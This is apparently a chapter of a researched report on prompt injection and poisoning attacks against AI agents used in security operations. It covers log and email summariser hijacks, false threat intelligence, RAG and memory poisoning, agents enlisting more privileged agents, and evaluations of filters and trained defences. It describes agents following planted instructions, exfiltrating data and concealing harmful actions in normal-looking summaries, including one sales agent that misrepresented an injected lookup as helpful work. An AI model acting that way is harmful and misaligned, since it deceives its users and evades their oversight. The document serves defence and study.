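Researchers have also attacked assistants that only summarise logs. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security firm Tenable, describes an attack on Google's assistant for cloud customers. An outsider could put an instruction in a web request's User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, and the assistant would follow it while explaining the log, for example by showing a phishing link. Users could see the planted text only by opening an extra panel. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google had fixed it by March 2025.

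Google's fix was to stop showing clickable links in log summaries. This makes phishing harder, but planted text can still change the rest of the summary, which was the weakness Pandey and Bhujang measured.

The security firm LevelBlue demonstrated that weakness in September 2025. Its post *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* explains how log text could make an agent misreport the details of an attack, omit the attack, or invent one as a distraction. One demonstration involved a summary of Windows event logs, but the post did not name the vendor. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* later identified the vendor as Microsoft, which had decided that the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

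Researchers carried out all of these attacks, but there is some evidence that criminals have also tried to deceive AI analysts. According to slides for a 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, people have observed injections aimed at AI-based analysis. An example in the slides, credited to the security firm Sygnia, directs a model to ignore obvious signs of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

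A better-documented case involves a malware file rather than a log. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs, which the researchers link with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. Its makers embedded 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures. SentinelLABS believes they wanted any AI tool examining the file to give up or refuse to continue, but doesn't report that any tool did.

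Prompt injections in logs should be easier to find than those in web pages, because a log preserves what the attacker wrote for as long as the company keeps it, while a website's owner can change a page at any time. A security team can search old entries for planted text, provided a person or an ordinary program does the search rather than the model the text was meant to deceive.

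## False threat reports and poisoned document stores

A company's logs record attacks on that company. To prepare for attacks it hasn't seen yet, the company uses threat intelligence, which is information defenders share about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure. Much of it begins as a post by someone the company has never heard of.

Honest mistakes and content poisoning can both mislead an agent. If a blogger wrongly names a harmless website as part of an attack, an agent that collects malicious addresses will add the website to its list, even though the post contains no injected instruction.

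### From a blog post to a blocking rule

The most directly usable details in a threat report are indicators of compromise, the traces that an attack leaves. These include a domain that malware contacts, the network address of a server, and the hash of a malicious file (a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that identifies it). Software can compare these with a company's traffic and files.

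*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes how a company turns a threat report into a working detection by hand. A senior engineer reads the report, pulls out the indicators, matches the attackers' methods to known techniques, writes queries for the monitoring software, and adjusts them until they stop raising false alarms. One good report usually takes two to ten engineer-days, so most reports never become detections. Some teams now give part of the job to a language model.

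Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, combined the designs in earlier research into one typical automated pipeline.

1. Collect. Programs gather text from social media, security blogs, forums, vendors' reports and vulnerability databases.
2. Analyse. A classifier picks out the texts about security, and other models extract the indicators and methods.
3. Validate. An analyst reviews the resulting alerts on a dashboard. The approved ones go into a standard format such as STIX, which other organisations' software can read.
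4. Score. The pipeline rates how severe and how urgent each threat is.
5. Act. The security team uses the results. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, list patches, new detection rules and changes to firewall settings among the possible actions.

A blocking rule that wrongly lists a supplier's domain can cut a company off from that supplier. A false report that nobody can exploit a flaw may lead the company to leave it unpatched, and this error is harder to notice.

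A company that read only established publishers would learn about some threats late. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier research that found tweets about security flaws posted up to 148 days before the flaws appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. Trusted publishers can also go out of date or be hacked.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar workflow at Microsoft. A crawler collects articles, and analysts decide which ones matter and search for more evidence. The result is a report for customers that includes indicators. One incident typically takes several hours. The four models that Chen and colleagues tested on this work found most of the articles worth pursuing but also accepted many that were not. They also had trouble telling correct information from incorrect, so the workflow checks their output against outside databases and with human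 experts.

### Fake text at the first filter

A fake must first get past the classifier in the second step. Shafee and colleagues tested this classifier by having GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 tweets about security so that each kept its style and three most important words but no longer had anything to do with security. One example announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" with a performance rating of 10/10. In security, RCE means remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, and 10/10 is the highest severity score.

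Three security professionals removed 1,340 unconvincing fakes, leaving 9,734. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of these as security news. GPT-4o accepted 75%, although it had written them, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. For fakes based on threat reports from 2020 to 2024 instead of tweets, the rates were 97%, 81% and 74%.

The 97% partly reflects the test's design, because the team revised its prompt until more than 80% of the output got past that classifier. The fakes also made no false claims about real threats. They could fill a dashboard with noise and waste analysts' time, but the test didn't measure whether a model would treat a false indicator as real. A false report about a real product would probably pass this filter even more easily, because it would be about security and the classifier doesn't check whether reports are true.

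Some pipelines retrain the classifier on alerts that analysts have confirmed, so fake reports that analysts mistakenly confirm can do lasting damage. Shafee and colleagues added 9,402 fakes to the training data over seven rounds. By the end, the classifier missed half of the real security tweets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that are right with the share of real cases it finds, fell from 0.93 after the first round to 0.57. The score was still 0.90 after 4,500 fakes, so an attacker would need analysts to approve thousands of them.

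### Whether people notice

Analysts may well approve false threat reports. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on security texts, had it write threat reports, and asked people to separate these from genuine ones. The participants could not tell them apart, whatever their background in computer science.

Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, got the same result from specialists. They showed 100 short texts to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. Half came from a very small model the team had trained on a desktop computer. On average the participants were right 49.95% of the time, no better than chance, and only one of the 21 scored above 60%. The team had picked the model's most realistic output, and a short text gives a reader less to check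 than a full report.

On the same texts, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o and 66% for Llama 4.

Both studies tested whether machine-written text can be recognized, not whether false text can. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would pass some false reports that attackers wrote by hand and reject some correct ones that analysts wrote with a model. The results do suggest that reviewers can't rely on clumsy writing to spot a fake, so they have to check the facts, which takes far longer.

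### How one error reaches many organisations

Suppose a blogger wrongly names a supplier's domain as malicious. One company's pipeline extracts the domain and shares it with an industry group. A second company imports the group's list, and a commercial feed copies the domain from there. Each copy appears under a more respectable name than the one before. When the nightly agent looks up the domain, it finds three sources that agree, but all three trace back to the same blog post.

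False claims about data breaches already spread this way. According to Shafee and colleagues, criminals on web forums repeatedly offer stolen data that turns out to be invented or years old. News sites and threat feeds often repeat the claims before anyone has verified them, and defenders waste time on them. The paper cites a case from January 2024 in which the car rental company Europcar denied a breach affecting 50 million users and said the data was fake. The sellers in such cases probably want money and corrupt threat feeds only as a side effect.

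*AuthRank* (2025), which proposes a way to score the credibility of sources, warns that attackers can easily put falsified reports and indicators into open feeds. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) needed 30 to 60 minutes for each of the false security write-ups in *Poisoned Playbooks*, and one such text can mislead every agent that retrieves it.

### Two conditions for poisoning a document store

Many pipelines store the reports they collect and use RAG to answer questions from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies what a false document needs in order to change an answer.

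It has to meet a retrieval condition. The search software turns the question *Q* and each stored text *T* into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are:

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *f* and *g* are the programs that produce the numbers for questions and texts, respectively. The software passes the *k* highest-scoring texts to the model, and the false text must be one of them.

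The text must also meet a generation condition, meaning that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote each text to work as the model's only context, reasoning that it would then be likely to work alongside other texts too.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will score very high in the search but gives the model no answer to use. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each false text in two parts, one to score well in the search and one to give the model the false answer.

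In the experiments, the attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. The attacker could not see the stored documents or try the model. When the attacker added five false texts per question to 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in a standard test set. Five earlier attacks each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions.

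The store's size gave so little protection because a false text competes only with genuine texts on the same subject. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines retrieval by itself and notes that a document resembling the question can push genuine evidence out of the short list the model receives. Losing that evidence can spoil an answer even if the model disregards the false document.

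According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only if the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those the software fetches. This makes the attack much harder on a well-covered subject but only slightly harder on an obscure one.

Unlike the original test, systems in everyday use cut each document into pieces and use a second program, called a reranker, to pick the pieces that best answer the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a false document's similarity to the question survived in its best piece. With the smallest pieces, the median for PoisonedRAG was 32%, and a piece needed about 70% to get reliably past the reranker. With pieces four times as large, the median was about 71%. The paper also showed that an attacker who plans for the cutting can avoid most of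 the loss, so a company shouldn't count on cutting as a defence.

The effect of the store's size is less settled than the original result suggests. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack became less successful as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the original 97% success rate among millions of documents, and suggests that the rate depends heavily on the setup.

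A newer attack, described in *ToxicRAG* (2026), needs only one false text per question. The text contains no instruction and presents the attacker's answer as a recent change to something that used to be true. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, this attack had the highest success rate of those compared. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the main tests used only a sample of the documents. Still, the approach would suit threat intelligence, where genuine advisories often correct earlier ones.

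Defences against these attacks can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without false documents, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks, but they also made the model give the attacker's answer in cases where it otherwise would not have. The usual attack success rate does not show this because it counts all wrong answers together, without separating those the defence caused.

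### Why new threats are the hardest case

Most of these experiments use general knowledge questions that many genuine documents answer correctly, but a newly announced flaw may have only one write-up. Park and colleagues tested that situation.

Researchers built an agent that works out how to exploit security flaws and can consult 8,651 stored write-ups. For each flaw, they wrote one more write-up containing a false claim, such as that a built-in protection blocks the attack. They counted the agent as misled only if its plan depended on that claim, not if it merely repeated it.

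Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim every time for three well-documented flaws, including the 2021 Log4Shell flaw. It accepted the false claim for seven of eight flaws that became public after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the database program Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted the false claim about that flaw, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about how Redis works to reject it.

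Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent could check a claim against.

| Evidence available to the agent | What happened to the false claim |
|---|---|
| Code or settings that the agent can read | Almost always rejected |
| Only what the model learned in training | Depended on the model; newer ones rejected more |
| Neither | Accepted almost every time |

They assigned the real flaws to these levels partly by looking at which claims the agent had accepted, so the table sorts the results more than it predicts them. For the recent flaws, they also chose claims that nobody could check against the public description, and in some of the other tests they removed correct write-ups from the store. Seven out of eight is therefore a worst case. But conditions are often like this in the first days after a flaw is announced, when a company most needs to know whether to patch.

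Other companies' models did no better when there was no competing write-up alongside the false one. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted the false claim in all nine practice exercises they attempted. In some cases, an agent dismissed a real vulnerability.

Two simple remedies partly worked. Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. In five exercises, this cut acceptance from 100% to about zero, but in those exercises the agent had source code to check. Having the agent compare several sources also helped, as long as one of them was correct. When a flaw is new, perhaps nobody has published a correct account yet, and a search for other sources may find only copies of the first report. An attacker could also publish several reports that agree, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

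None of the agents tried to verify the claims themselves, for instance by checking the exact software version or testing whether the supposed protection existed. An agent with a safe place to run such tests could settle some of these claims without a second source.

Comparing sources is also difficult because honest sources disagree too. Meng and colleagues used established tests and real threat reports to study how models fail at threat intelligence when nobody is attacking them. They sorted the failures into three kinds, which can occur together.

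| Kind of failure | General-purpose models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a coincidence as a link, such as blaming a group because it uses a common tool | 20.4% of cases | 11.6% |
| Confusion over sources that contradict one another | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Poor reasoning about unfamiliar threats | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The security agents did clearly better than the general models on the first two kinds but hardly better on the third. They failed more often than the general models, 28.3% of the time against 22.3%, on the part of the third kind that used patterns from emerging threats the model had not seen. Specialised training seems to help mostly with threats that defenders already know.

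Models also have trouble with long reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports and found that they gave inconsistent answers and did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a better model can't look up a fact that nobody has published.

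### Confirmed cases

Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed cases of attackers poisoning a threat intelligence platform are "rarely disclosed publicly". The closest real examples they give are the false breach claims. Shafee and colleagues ran their attacks on a model pipeline with public datasets, and Park and colleagues used a private copy of a document store, so neither experiment shows how often attackers try this on platforms in use.

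As with RSS items, cases may be missing partly because they are hard to spot. A harmless website on a blocklist looks like an ordinary false alarm, and a flaw that nobody patched looks like an oversight. An investigator who finds an injected instruction in an old email or log entry can be fairly sure that someone planted it, but a false threat report reads just like an honest mistake, so the investigator would still have to show that its author was lying.

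## Summaries, stored memory and agents that read other agents' output

Agents usually rewrite what they read when they summarise it, save notes for later or hand work to other agents. The new text seems to come from the agent, even if a stranger supplied the content.

Suppose a stranger files a support ticket about bounced emails with the company that runs the nightly agent. The stranger adds a false sentence about the mail server update, which the software's maker has urged everyone to install because it closes a security hole. The sentence could travel like this:

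| Stage | The text | What a reader can tell about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | "Your IT staff told me they've put off the mail server update because it loses messages." | A customer wrote it |
| Summary of the day's tickets | Customer reports bounced emails. IT has put off the mail server update because it loses messages. | It came from a ticket, but the second sentence looks like a fact about the company |
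| Morning briefing | Mail server update on hold because of lost messages. | The agent wrote it |
| Task in the tracker | Keep the mail server update on hold until the fault is fixed. | The agent opened it |
| Agent's saved notes | The mail server update is on hold. | Nothing |

Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before. But at the first step, the summary drops "Your IT staff told me", the only words that mark the claim as hearsay. The agent may then leave the software maker's warning out of the briefing, because the company seems to have dealt with it already.

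Technical defences can lose track of the origin in the same way. AI companies train models to give fetched text little authority, but a summary of that text is the model's own output. The experimental model by Zhang and colleagues labels outside text 3 and the model's earlier output 1, so a summary of the ticket would be labelled 1 unless the software carried over the original 3. A later section covers labels designed to survive summarising.

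### False figures in email summaries

A manipulated summary can leave out a warning, add a false urgent request, or repeat an instruction for the next program to read. Omissions were the main problem in the tests on security logs. Researchers have also made email summaries omit true facts and include false ones at the same time.

In August 2026 the security firm Forcepoint published *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney's account of a small experiment with a summariser he built himself, not a commercial product. An Outlook add-in passed each email to a script, which joined the headers and body into one text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a two-sentence prompt asking for a summary.

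Gibney hid a passage in one email by setting the text to zero size. The hidden passage made up 472 of the 1,009 characters the model received. It described the visible email as an outdated draft, gave a different date and invoice amount, and included an instruction for the model not to mention the change. Gibney decided what he would count before he ran the test.

| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden passage |
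|---|---|---|
| False invoice amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the summaries mentioned the hidden passage or the supposed draft, so a reader had no reason to open the email and check. Outlook's editor strips most hidden styling from pasted text, but the styling survived when Gibney sent the email from a program.

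The ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Gibney tested one message on one model and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, to zero, so repeating the test adds little. He also left out every recommended safeguard and called his setup "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built". ReversingLabs, a security company that covered the test, nevertheless reported that he thought the test proved the attack reliable "in production conditions".

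Steve Wilson, who leads OWASP's project on generative AI security, told ReversingLabs that companies can look for text that the recipient can't see, instead of always judging whether a sentence is malicious. Hidden text is much easier to detect, he said.

That would have caught the August email, but not every email in Gibney's next test. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Gibney made six versions of an email containing a forged second message. He left the forged text in plain view, pushed it down with 30 blank lines, or hid it, and made each of these three versions with and without an instruction to the model.

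The forged message had its own sender, recipient, date and subject line, so it looked like a newer email in the same thread. The real email mentioned an unpaid invoice for €8,650, and the forged one raised this to €46,200. According to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, the false amount and date appeared in all 60 summaries, ten for each version, even when Gibney hid nothing and included no instruction. With an instruction, all four true facts he was tracking disappeared. Without one, the 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the correct information.

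In the versions without an instruction, the model reported the latest position in the thread, which is roughly what people want from a summary. This is content poisoning, and it resembles the attack in *ToxicRAG*, which presents a false answer as a recent change. A search for hidden text or commands would find nothing.

The mail program had received one message from one sender, so it could have exposed the forgery. But Gibney's script merged the real headers with the body, which left the model no reliable way to tell real headers from forged ones. This test had the same limits as the first, with no safeguards and a temperature of zero.

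### A false alert in Copilot's summary

The security firm Permiso tested a real product, Microsoft's Copilot, in early 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways of getting a summary of the same kind of email:

- Outlook's "Summarize" button refused to process an obvious injection. When the researchers placed the injection in a longer, more realistic email, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included traces of the planted text.
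- The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was more cautious and mostly ignored or refused the instruction, though it complied in some mail programs.
- Copilot in Teams was the easiest to manipulate. It gave a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end.

An employee would probably think of all three as the same assistant. A company that had tested only the Outlook pane could have concluded that Copilot was fairly safe.

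The researchers used the weakness to add a fake security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to "secure" the account. In one test, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put them into the link's address, so clicking it would have sent the messages to the attacker. The earlier EchoLeak attack used Copilot to steal data in a similar way but didn't require a click.

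Like the developer Apollo Raines, Permiso expects people to trust an assistant more than an email. Neither Permiso nor Gibney tested this on users, and Permiso published no success rates. IT Brew (2025) reported on an earlier demonstration, in July 2025, in which hidden text made Google's Gemini add a false warning and a fake support number to an email summary.

Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out its fix on March 11. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no exploitation.

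Commenting on Gibney's first test, Wilson said he had seen no evidence that criminals were routinely using indirect injection in email on a large scale. The phishing emails Mascellino described in October show that some criminals have tried to manipulate summaries, but not that they succeeded.

### What the agent remembers

A manipulated summary does more damage if the agent saves it. A language model doesn't retain anything between sessions, but products with a memory feature save text after a session and add it to the prompts of later ones. An injection can therefore take effect long after the user has closed the page it came from.

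Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrated this with a five-step attack on a travel chatbot built with Amazon Bedrock Agents.

1. An attacker persuades a user to give the chatbot the address of a travel guide with hidden text.
2. The chatbot reads the page and answers the user's question normally. The hidden text targets a later step, so nothing looks wrong.
3. When the session ends, a model summarises it for the memory. The record of the session includes the web page. The attacker has imitated the markers around this record, so the planted text appears to be part of the summariser's own instructions.
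4. The model includes the attacker's instructions in its summary as an extra goal, and the software saves them.
5. Days later, the user returns to book a trip. The chatbot makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages.

The planted text arrived as the output of a tool, but after it was summarized, the software placed it among the system instructions, which gave it more authority. Developers can keep such memories for up to 365 days.

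Amazon's standard summary template made this easier. It included the line "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation" and required sections for the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but none for what outsiders had written. An instruction from a web page therefore fit none of these sections, and the model created a new topic for it.

Unit 42 did not consider this a flaw in Amazon's service, and it had left Amazon's optional protections off. Amazon replied that Bedrock Guardrails, its filter for prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections could stop this attack but reported no test with them on. Such a test is worth running because Shah found that Amazon's filter did not inspect the text returned by tools. Unit 42 also gave no success rate for the attack.

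*Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of attack "sleeper" memory poisoning, because the planted memory lies unused until a later conversation. The delay makes an investigation harder, since an employee who notices something odd on Friday has little reason to suspect a document from Monday. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical case of this kind in an article based on flaws that Johann Rehberger and two other researchers had reported. Microsoft 365 Copilot now records each change to its memory in the organisation's audit log, so investigators can at least see when a memory changed.

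Deleting a source does not delete what an agent has stored from it. If the company's support staff recognised the false ticket and deleted it, the nightly agent's notes would still record the update as on hold. Someone would have to find every summary, task and note derived from the ticket, which is difficult if none of them refers to it.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

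Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in finance, health, law and other industries, and one was a security vendor. A free software package provided ready-made code for the buttons, and its promoters advertised it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Unlike injections in web pages and tickets, these prompts require the visitor to click a button, which sends the text to the model as the visitor's own request. Even a model that perfectly separated users' instructions from outsiders' text would therefore follow it. Microsoft notes that hidden text in emails, documents and web pages can also plant memories without such a button.

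The figures count only attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the recommendation or whether their later advice changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a manipulated recommendation is fictional.

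Comparing sources was one of the few remedies that helped in the experiments by Park and colleagues, but a planted recommendation could still bias the comparison. An agent that had saved a note calling one vendor authoritative might side with that vendor whenever threat reports disagreed, even if every report it read was honest. Microsoft adds that the agent's trust could extend to comments and forum posts that strangers write on the vendor's site.

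Some agents can also access one another's memories. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes a finding that Unit 42 published in April 2026 about AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit created permissions that let any agent read and alter the memory of every other agent in the same account. An injection that took over one agent could therefore plant text in the memory of another that had never read the attacker's page. Amazon replied that these permissions "should never be used in a production system".

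### A weak agent enlists a stronger one

A company can protect itself by giving the agent that reads strangers' text very few privileges, but this works only if that agent can't ask a more powerful one for help. Kumar's *PromptSpy* illustrates the risk with a simulated email pipeline in which each agent uses the previous agent's output, but it reports no measured results. The security firm AppOmni demonstrated the risk on a real product.

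Now Assist is the set of AI agents in ServiceNow, which many companies use for internal IT tickets. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of its ready-made agents for an administrator. One read tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and change records.

Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.

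When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, ServiceNow's software brought in the second agent, which copied the confidential text. The low-privileged user could then read it by opening their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The access rules had blocked the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, as designed. But Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts them, in this case the administrator, not those of the person who wrote the text. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

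The Jira attack by Waizel and colleagues also put private data in the attacker's own ticket, but in that attack a single connected model could both read the ticket and write the reply. In ServiceNow, the agent that read the ticket did not need the ability to change records, because it could pass that work to another agent.

The agents could find each other because ServiceNow's default settings put agents that served the same chat channel on the same team and made each new agent visible to its teammates. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation, so customers had to change the settings themselves. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since on November 19 it announced a product that monitors these agents (AppOmni, 2025).

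AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties on separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that changes records. It also recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, because the attack works only if the tools run without supervision.

If the nightly agent needed approval, any change would wait until the staff arrived. But the employee who decides whether to keep the mail server update on hold might well check the morning briefing first, which includes the stranger's claim. To catch the error, the employee would have to ask the IT staff or find the original ticket.

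## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

Several defences are meant to stop an agent from acting on injected instructions. A company can remove text that a person wouldn't see, mark the rest as outside material, and scan it for attacks. The maker of the model can train it to ignore instructions in such material. A later section covers defences for cases where an attacker has already deceived the model.

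### Removing hidden text

One defence gives the model only the text a person would see. A program works out how an email or web page would look on screen, then removes HTML comments, text that is zero-sized or matches the background colour, and invisible characters such as Unicode tags. This removes little of value from legitimate messages. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text, but a summary can do without it. Deleting every tag character also turns the Scottish flag emoji into a plain black flag.

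Cleaning would have removed the hidden passage in Gibney's first test, but not the visible forged message in his second test or the EchoLeak email, which read like a normal business request.

Attackers lose little by leaving injected instructions visible, because hiding text only keeps it from people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attempts that hid or encoded the instruction succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as attempts that placed it inside ordinary-looking content. The comparison is rough, since many attempts combined several techniques.

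### Marking text as data

Software can put markers around outside text and tell the model that everything between them is data. Panthi and colleagues found that this usually helps when nobody is trying to defeat the markers.

An attacker can write a fake end marker and follow it with text that seems to come from the user. In the competition, attempts with fake markers or similar tricks succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Software can make forgery harder by choosing a new random marker for each message. One marking method, spotlighting, can also put a special character between the words of the outside text to mark the whole passage.

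*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that developers can use to check their own agents for injections, and it still found them when spotlighting protected the agent. The tool sends an agent realistic questions that are likely to bring up outside text, then searches the agent's records for planted instructions. Because it was designed to make agents retrieve and reveal planted text, finding an injection doesn't prove that the agent would have carried it out.

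Even an unforgeable marker works only if the model respects it. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 as a sales agent in Salesforce's Agentforce. The system prompt told the model to treat customer records as passive data and to report any instructions it found there. The model still followed a fake internal note in one record and looked up an unrelated company's deals, telling the user that it was checking for an existing deal. This is a single example from a vendor, but it shows how a model can present an injected step as helpful work.

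### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to resist injections. In one common method, they give the model a task along with outside text that contains a planted instruction, then train it to prefer an answer that does the task over one that follows the planted instruction. Meta's SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared the two models as email assistants. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. In each pair, one email falsely claimed the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to either email.

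| Model | Replied to the neutral email | Replied to the email with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The false claim made little difference. Even without an attack, Llama often overstepped the user's request, and SecAlign did so much more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer the untested explanation that the training may have suppressed responses to typical attack wording without teaching the model to judge what the user had authorised.

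SecAlign was also worse than Llama at reporting attacks. Both models were told to flag anything suspicious while summarising emails that contained 4,300 human-written injections. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A security team would want to know about the injections SecAlign didn't flag, since they show that someone is attacking the company.

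These results come from one trained model and don't show that training fails in general. In the competition, the Claude and GPT models had much lower attack success rates than the other families, including SecAlign. Anthropic and OpenAI use several kinds of training and don't publish all of it. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's resistance and its score on a hard science test, so a company can't assume that a more capable model resists attacks better.

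### Scanning for attacks

A detector scores text for signs of an attack, and the software blocks the text or warns someone if the score is too high. Some detectors are small separate models that read the text before the agent does. Others, called probes, examine the numbers inside the agent's own model as it processes the text.

Detectors trained on obvious attacks miss subtle ones, such as the log entries that got past nearly every filter Shah tried. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on all 8,400 emails from their pairs and measured how often each version scored an email with a false claim higher than a neutral one. The rates were 43% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

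No detector could have done this job well from the email alone, because the same claim of permission is harmless if the user did give it. The detectors could not see the user's instructions to check.

False alarms are another problem, because most text is harmless. The log filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested blocked one harmless line in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found only about 8 injected web pages per million. A filter with the same error rate on web pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 8 injected pages, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

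### A public competition to attack agents

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in a March 2026 paper. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes.

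Each participant picked a scenario and one of 13 models, whose names were hidden. They could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. After seeing the agent's response, they could try again or submit the attack for judging.

An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. After Gray Swan removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 succeeded.

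In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox also contains a fake marketing email that an attacker wrote to make the assistant mark a real email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the paper's example, the assistant did both, and its summary looked normal.

The nightly agent would be exposed to the same attack if it could mark emails as read. The attack sends no data outside the company, so blocking outgoing connections would not help. An employee who later looked for unread messages would miss the deadline too.

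Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were 1.0% and 1.3% against two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% against Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those did not count as successes because its final answer revealed the attack. The 16% figure matters more for an agent that works overnight, because if it forwards a file at 2 a.m., the user reads about it in the morning briefing, too late to stop it.

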